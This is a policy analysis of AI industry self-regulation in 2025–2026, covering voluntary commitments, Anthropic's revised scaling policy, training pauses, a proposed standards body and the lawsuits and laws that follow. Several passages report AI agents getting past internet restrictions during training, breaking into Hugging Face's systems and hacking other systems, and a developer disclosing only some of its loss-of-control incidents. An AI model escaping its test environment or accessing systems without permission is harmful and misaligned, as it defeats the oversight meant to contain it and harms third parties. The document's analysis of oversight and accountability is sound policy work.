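In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted eight voluntary commitments from the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. The White House set no penalties and created no system for checking compliance.

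Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

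The companies did best on commitments that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market the models. The average score for watermarking and similar marking of AI-generated content was 92 percent, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had little or nothing to mark.

They did much worse at showing that they protected their model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, and the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government.

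A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. A company with a high score might have taken the same steps without making the promise. Wang and colleagues gave credit for some modest efforts. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

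The pattern still fits the compliance formula. Where outsiders couldn't see whether a company had done the work, the chance of detection was close to zero, and so was the expected penalty. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as compliance, and that companies publicly report their progress after about six months. The White House accord of September 2026, which also has no penalties, does not require such a report.

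### What the Frontier Model Forum has and hasn't done

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety association, had the six highest scores in the 2025 study. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped, since it published technical reports intended partly to help members keep their commitments. But its members were also among the largest and richest companies in the study, and most were among the first to sign the commitments, so they might have scored just as well without the Forum.

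The Forum has been most useful as a place to exchange information. Seven companies earned the point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, largely because of the Forum. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities in their models. Companies have their own reasons to take part, because each learns something useful from the others.

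The Forum does not appear to have ever fined, expelled or publicly criticized a member, though by the summer of 2026 it had good reason to criticize several. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. All four belong to the Forum, directly or through a parent company, but they broke none of its rules because it had never required them to keep such promises.

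The institute based its finding on its latest ratings, for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. They scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

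The companies have been better at publishing information than at planning how to keep control of far more capable AI, a difference the average grades don't show. The Future of Life Institute gave the best company a B+ for sharing information, but no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, the subject that covers those plans.

These are expert opinions, not measurements. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, some reviewers are well-known critics of the industry, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the companies' response to it.

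But the finding about pause promises doesn't depend on anyone's grading, because the companies changed their published policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the companies weakened their promises at a bad time, because governments had not yet replaced the voluntary system with anything durable.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

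The best-documented retreat came from Anthropic, the company with the highest grade. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. The policy set danger thresholds and the safeguards a model would need at each one. Anthropic would pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. It kept its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but turned some stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry. These include security that could stop a foreign government from stealing its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

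Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in the post announcing the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A model might pass every quick test of biological knowledge without anyone knowing whether it could help a terrorist, and more powerful models had arrived by the time slower laboratory studies were finished. Second, the company had hoped that a crossed threshold would prompt governments to act, but the US federal government had not.

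The old promise was never as firm as it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an escape clause in a footnote. In its later form, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

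Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They think it is better for Anthropic to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to retain one it wouldn't follow, and they value the regular risk reports it now publishes. They also accept that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless.

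Both reactions are reasonable. Anthropic may well have been right that pausing alone would do little good, but people had relied on the promise, and Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone else's consent. Once keeping it seemed too burdensome, the only penalty for dropping it was criticism. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then, and lists three more versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

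SAFA could help with the problem that Anthropic described. In its February policy, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models until their safeguards match those of its competitors, but only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can make a good case for their safety. Competitors rarely have such evidence about each other. SAFA's tests and audits could provide it, and Anthropic suggests in the policy that independent standards bodies and auditors might do this kind of work before governments do. But because the condition covers every competitor with a similar model, evidence about Google and OpenAI would not be enough if SpaceXAI or a Chinese developer had an equally capable model and no audits.

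### The pauses of 2026

Despite the earlier retreat from promises to pause, OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer and again in the autumn, and Anthropic later delayed its next model.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | A form of training on its newest models, for two weeks; it also put its largest training run on hold | The break-in at Hugging Face |
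| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got round limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of its latest model | Safety concerns |
| November to January | Anthropic | The main training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind the decision |

OpenAI's August changes will cost it money for much longer than two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If a training run costs $1 billion, a competitor without such a system would save about $200 million. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes,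 they have to stop the run, according to an August story in Fortune (2026).

In September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI paused the work until 1 October, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. The incident shows that the August improvements had not been enough.

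Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August, saying its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that had made OpenAI stop (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his essay, in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

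Anthropic delayed a model nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, although its competitors had not agreed to do the same. The February version of its policy does not seem to have required this. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had dismissed Anthropic's talk of a coordinated pause, telling Scientific American that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The delay is some evidence against that view. A company's written promises are evidently a poor guide to its conduct, and it sometimes does more than it promised.

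Still, it is hard to say how much these pauses achieved. They may have made the companies' own systems safer, which was their main purpose, but they hardly slowed the race. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, December 2026).

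The companies were also under unusual pressure at the time. Each decided for itself when to stop, what to stop and when the problem was fixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

The companies' situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it in July. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does best if it keeps going while the others stop. A company that can't check what its competitors are doing has good reason to assume they are still going. SAFA could not easily order a joint pause without risking an antitrust suit. But if one company announced a pause, SAFA could send an auditor to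 confirm it, so the others would at least know that company had stopped.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The AI record covers only three years. The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary rules without penalties, and much better data. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of others.

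The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters from pollution to emergency planning. The codes required companies to reduce their waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

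In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. American law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, and King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what each facility would normally emit, given its size and branch of the industry, and compared this with what it reported.

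King and Lenox found that companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. In their main analysis, members also improved more slowly after joining than non-members did. In a second analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They therefore found no sign that the program helped members reduce pollution faster, and some sign that it slowed them down.

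The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the members' progress would have looked impressive on its own. But members improved about as fast after 1990 as before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have worked better on non-members, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined. However, members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly, and the data do not cover accidents or worker safety, where the program might have done better.

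King and Lenox attribute the result partly to a "smoke screen". A company that joined could point to its membership when critics complained, and outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones. A SAFA certificate could have the same effect if developers that barely passed received the same certificate as those that took much greater care. Publishing each model's results with the certificate would reduce the problem.

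SAFA would resemble Responsible Care in its origins. Nash observed in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations adopt such codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. AI now fits that description. But SAFA's plan includes outside testing and accredited auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s. Another difference is that the dirtier chemical companies tended to join Responsible Care, while SAFA's founders are the three companies with the best safety grades, and the American company with a failing grade is not among them. If a SAFA certificate became valuable enough, it could attract companies that mainly wanted protection from criticism.

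The largest difference may be in the data. The law made members and non-members alike report the same kinds of emissions every year, and without those reports King and Lenox could not have shown that the program wasn't working. No such record exists for AI, so if SAFA's members improved no faster than other developers, researchers might be unable to tell.

The chemical industry eventually responded to the criticism. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article on his research, King cites a federal report that gave the study some of the credit for improving the program. Voluntary schemes can therefore improve, but this one took more than ten years and needed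 outsiders with good data.

### INPO and the nuclear industry

The nuclear power industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit every plant, grade it and tell the utility what to fix. The best-known account of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

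INPO kept its grades from the public but shared them with the utilities' chief executives at private meetings. An executive whose plant had done badly had to face colleagues who might lose their own reactors because of it. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. Leaving INPO would be very expensive, so V in the formula is large.

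The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backed up INPO. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the clearest example of how much INPO needed the NRC. INPO's inspectors had criticized the plant for years, and its owner had done little in response. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its management had to change, and its top executives left in 1988.

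The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than its reputation suggests. Every American nuclear utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. Plants became safer in the decade after Three Mile Island, but federal regulation also became stricter, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO rather than the NRC.

AI resembles nuclear power in that only a few companies run the most dangerous systems, the technology is hard for outsiders to judge, and a disaster at one company would hurt the rest. The main difference is competition. In the 1980s most utilities had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so an operator in Ohio lost nothing by explaining a safety improvement to one in Florida. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a few months' lead could be worth billions of dollars to one of them.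 A nuclear plant also can't move or copy itself, and its owner needs a license to run it.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 chemical companies | Every US nuclear utility | Three founders at first |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |
| Who checks compliance | Each company checks itself | INPO's inspectors | Outside testers and accredited auditors |
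| Private penalties | Expulsion, which the association never used | Pressure from other executives, higher insurance costs | Unknown |
| Government power over members | Pollution laws, but nobody enforced the codes | The NRC can close a plant | No agency has power to enforce SAFA's standards |
| Result | No faster improvement than non-members | Usually considered a success | Not yet running |

### When a promise changes conduct

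The chemical and nuclear cases differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results. In the Tuck article, King names two features that effective programs share: members face pressure from activists or the threat of government regulation, and someone impartial checks whether they comply. Responsible Care had little of either inside the program, while INPO had both.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. They were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to follow through if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

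Short and Toffel also found that facilities kept their commitments better when they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment, so a government threat may not always help. A company that makes a promise under threat may only want the regulator to go away. Frequent inspections, by contrast, continue after the promise and make it harder to break without being noticed. The 2005 model of self-regulation also depends on a government that can investigate, but it treats companies as purely selfish. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a company's reasons for making a promise matter too.

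SAFA's founders would do fairly well on motive, since they began working together before the White House reportedly told them to. But there is little of the surveillance that made the other companies' promises effective. A developer outside SAFA might also join only after causing a scandal, and judging by Short and Toffel's evidence, it would be among the members least likely to keep its word.

SAFA could follow INPO's use of the NRC by stating in its charter that it will send a failed audit to the relevant authorities if a member refuses to fix the problem. This threat would deter members more than a fine of a few million dollars, and if the rule applied automatically, SAFA would not need to win a vote against a founder. However, employees may tell an auditor less if they think the report could end up with a prosecutor. INPO limited this problem by keeping most of its findings private and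 going to the NRC only in extreme cases. A more basic difficulty for SAFA is that no federal agency has the power over AI models that the NRC has over reactors, so SAFA would have to send failed audits to officials who enforce other laws.

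## The laws and courts that apply anyway

The officials who might receive a failed audit from SAFA can use more laws than Trump's hands-off policy suggests. California and the European Union already regulate frontier developers, and New York will from January 2027. State attorneys general can also use consumer protection and nuisance laws that long predate AI. A company that resigns from SAFA is still subject to all of these laws.

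### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessment. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

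Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Employees who suffer retaliation for raising safety concerns can sue, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins. The attorney general enforces the rest of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 mainly turns a company's own promises into legal duties, because a large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined. It does not prescribe a test or make a developer wait for approval. Fortune (2026) reported a possible first case under the law in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty.

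Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

The last of these changes mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was injured. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither this incident nor similar ones at Anthropic and Meta triggered the law. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The proposal covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise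 confidential information.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the penalties for repeated violations can be higher. The act also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers.

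The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's sale in Europe, as The Next Web reported that month.

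| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
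| Can the enforcer keep a model off the market? | No | No | Yes |

The size of the fine matters greatly to a company that considers only money. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million. If breaking a rule would earn the developer €80 million, a 14 percent chance of paying that fine would be enough to deter it. A single $1 million penalty would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught.

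The European powers are still untested. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover these incidents. The laws in both California and Europe may thus fail to cover accidents during development because they were written for released products.

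### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring.

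The state's investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Even so, Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. SAFA could not issue subpoenas, so it would have to negotiate for anything a member did not want to hand over.

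Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If the court instead counted each of a million Californians who had received a misleading safety claim, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted this way against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at only $1,250 per violation.

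OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He also said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies' failures might help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knew how to contain such agents reliably, but they would not excuse its own.

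Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the break-in, over ChatGPT's safety, mainly for children. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT.

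Florida's motion uses OpenAI's own requests for regulation against it. Uthmeier's lawyers argue that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Pusateri replied that AI policy should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). This is a reasonable objection to regulation by lawsuit, since an injunction against OpenAI would leave Google and Anthropic free to continue. A county judge would also have to decide which guardrails were good enough without a technical staff. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

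A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a third case in San Francisco on 29 September. Duball calls it a class action, but other accounts describe a suit by the nonprofit itself. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission.

A California law in force since January prevents a developer from defending itself by saying that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. OpenAI therefore cannot use the defense that its agents acted on their own, but it can still dispute whether it acted "knowingly". A court may also have to decide whether a nonprofit can sue over a break-in at someone else's company. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

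Other states are also investigating. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that wants answers from OpenAI. At least eight states had separately sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbots by the time California filed its case. No single official can stop regulation by many attorneys general, though it is slow and uneven.

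### Whether a SAFA standard would protect a defendant

In a negligence case, a company that followed SAFA's standards could cite them as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, but a court could still find it negligent. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

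Hand later expressed the duty of care as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss. Suppose better isolation of a test network costs $2 million and prevents a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected loss is $10 million, so a court could find the developer negligent for leaving the network as it was, even if SAFA's standard did not require better isolation.

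Breaking a SAFA standard would hurt a defendant more than following it would help. Bonta already alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It is difficult to prove that a company lied about taking safety seriously, but it would be much easier if the company had advertised a SAFA certificate that required weekly checks of its test networks and then skipped the checks. This legal risk would give SAFA's promises some of the force they lack on their own, but it would also give the founders' lawyers a reason to keep the standards vague.

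The Federal Trade Commission could also act against a deceptive safety claim, though it generally can't impose a fine for a first offense of this kind. Duball points out that Trump did not include the commission when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

SB 53 is another way to make SAFA's rules binding. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses industry-consensus best practices. If Google promised in its framework to follow SAFA's testing standard, California could fine it for breaking that promise. Google could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

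SAFA could also be sued. In 2000 an appeals court in Washington state upheld a verdict against a swimming pool trade association in favor of a man paralyzed in a diving accident. The association had kept its standard for diving boards despite evidence that some divers were at risk. If SAFA learned that one of its tests missed a serious danger and left the test unchanged, an injured person might similarly argue that SAFA had a duty to change it. Courts in other states have not always agreed that a standards body owes such a duty.

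Only a legislature could make compliance a full defense. California considered this in 2025 with SB 813, which would have protected developers from tort claims if they met the standards of a private body licensed by the attorney general. By September 2026 the bill had changed considerably, and Nair describes it as requiring independent risk assessments. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and a bill on standards for AI auditors on 9 September, while both awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision.

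### The federal proposals

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law in June. The law would copy the main elements of the state laws and then override the states, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not stop a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The safeguard would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time, which is worrying because the office is small.

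Eight days later Anthropic and Amodei proposed rules much closer to aviation regulation. Under their proposal, the government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse the release of one already on the market. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, and the FAA can ground the fleet if it later finds a fault, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

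In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed mandatory government testing, according to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Ted Cruz blocked a bill from Warner to create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Earlier that month, though, Cruz was working on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described it as the only one with a chance before 2027.

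Anthropic's next proposal was weaker than its June plan. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, The Next Web reported that month.

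Six weeks later Amodei asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would control the rules meant to restrain them. Requirements this expensive could keep smaller rivals out, but they would also restrict Anthropic, and no other proposal here would let the government intervene before a model is finished.

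| Proposal | What the government could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Test a model but not stop its release | A company proposal |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Block or reverse a release after a failed test | A company proposal |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Examine a model for 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | Terms still under negotiation in September | Not law |
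| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Block a model after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
| Amodei's outline, November | Put evaluators in laboratories and block risky training | An outline, less than a week old |

Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Trump could also veto any bill that passes.

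The companies' requests are some evidence that they do not intend SAFA to replace the law. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments", and according to Khan, it accepted liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption. In his November outline, two months after reports of SAFA appeared, Amodei still wanted the government to be able to overrule the companies. Anthropic's October draft is less reassuring, because if evaluators needed no license, buyers and courts might rely on SAFA's accreditation to tell good evaluators from bad ones. That would give the founders influence over a legal requirement.

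### Does self-regulation delay a law or prepare one?

Voluntary rules can delay a law by making it seem less urgent. Legislators have little time, and a working SAFA would give opponents of regulation a good argument for waiting. Companies therefore have an incentive to offer enough self-regulation to weaken the campaign for a law.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett analyzed this incentive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). The basic idea needs only a little arithmetic. Supporters of a law will campaign for it if

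q × (W − S) > C

where q is their chance of success, W is the value of the law to the public, S is the value of the voluntary rules already in place and C is the cost of the campaign. Suppose W is 100, q is 50 percent and C is 30. Without voluntary rules, the expected gain is 50 and the campaign goes ahead. If companies offer rules worth 45, the expected gain falls to 27.5 and the supporters give up.

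The public may still benefit. Voluntary rules worth 45 are better than a campaign with an expected net value of 20 (a 50% chance of 100, minus 30). But if supporters believe the rules are worth 45 and they are really worth 10, the companies have avoided a law and the public is worse off. Without independent audits, outsiders could easily make this mistake about SAFA.

In the video game industry, voluntary rules headed off a law. After Senate hearings on violent games in 1993, Joe Lieberman and Herb Kohl introduced a bill for a federal commission that could impose ratings if the industry failed to produce an adequate system of its own. The industry launched the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, and Congress dropped the bill. The system seems to have worked reasonably well. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission sent teenagers into shops without their parents to try to buy games rated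 for ages 17 and over, and only 13 percent succeeded.

Sacks's preferred model for AI, film ratings, is similar. But a government agency could check the game ratings by sending a teenager to a shop, and a mistake meant a child got an unsuitable game. A mistake in a frontier safety test is harder to detect and could do far more damage.

Self-regulation can also do the technical work for a later law. When the US Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, it told the government to adopt existing consensus standards quickly instead of writing new ones. The new agency, OSHA, turned thousands of private provisions into law in 1971, giving workers legal protection years earlier than they otherwise might have had it.

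Many provisions of the private standards that OSHA adopted into law were trivial or out of date, and OSHA revoked more than 900 of them in 1978. Its exposure limits for several hundred chemicals came largely from a list that a private association of hygienists had published in 1968, and many still apply. A SAFA benchmark adopted into law in the same way could become useless within a year but remain compulsory for decades, unless Congress let an agency update it.

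In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required auditing, reporting and a way to shut models down. The following year he signed SB 53, which made large developers publish the kind of safety framework that many of them already had. Anthropic supported it. Without the voluntary frameworks, California would have had to invent the requirement. For the same reason, Khan considers published frameworks and transparency reports the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to put into practice. But SB 53 required little more than the leading companies already did, which suggests that voluntary practice can limit a law as well as prepare the way for it.

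In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, a Dispatch article about SB 813, Anton Leicht worries that if private bodies do the technical work, governments will have less reason to hire experts and learn how AI works, leaving them less able to take over later. He accepts private governance only if governments also invest seriously in their own capacity. CAISI's troubles fit this concern, though they began before SAFA existed.

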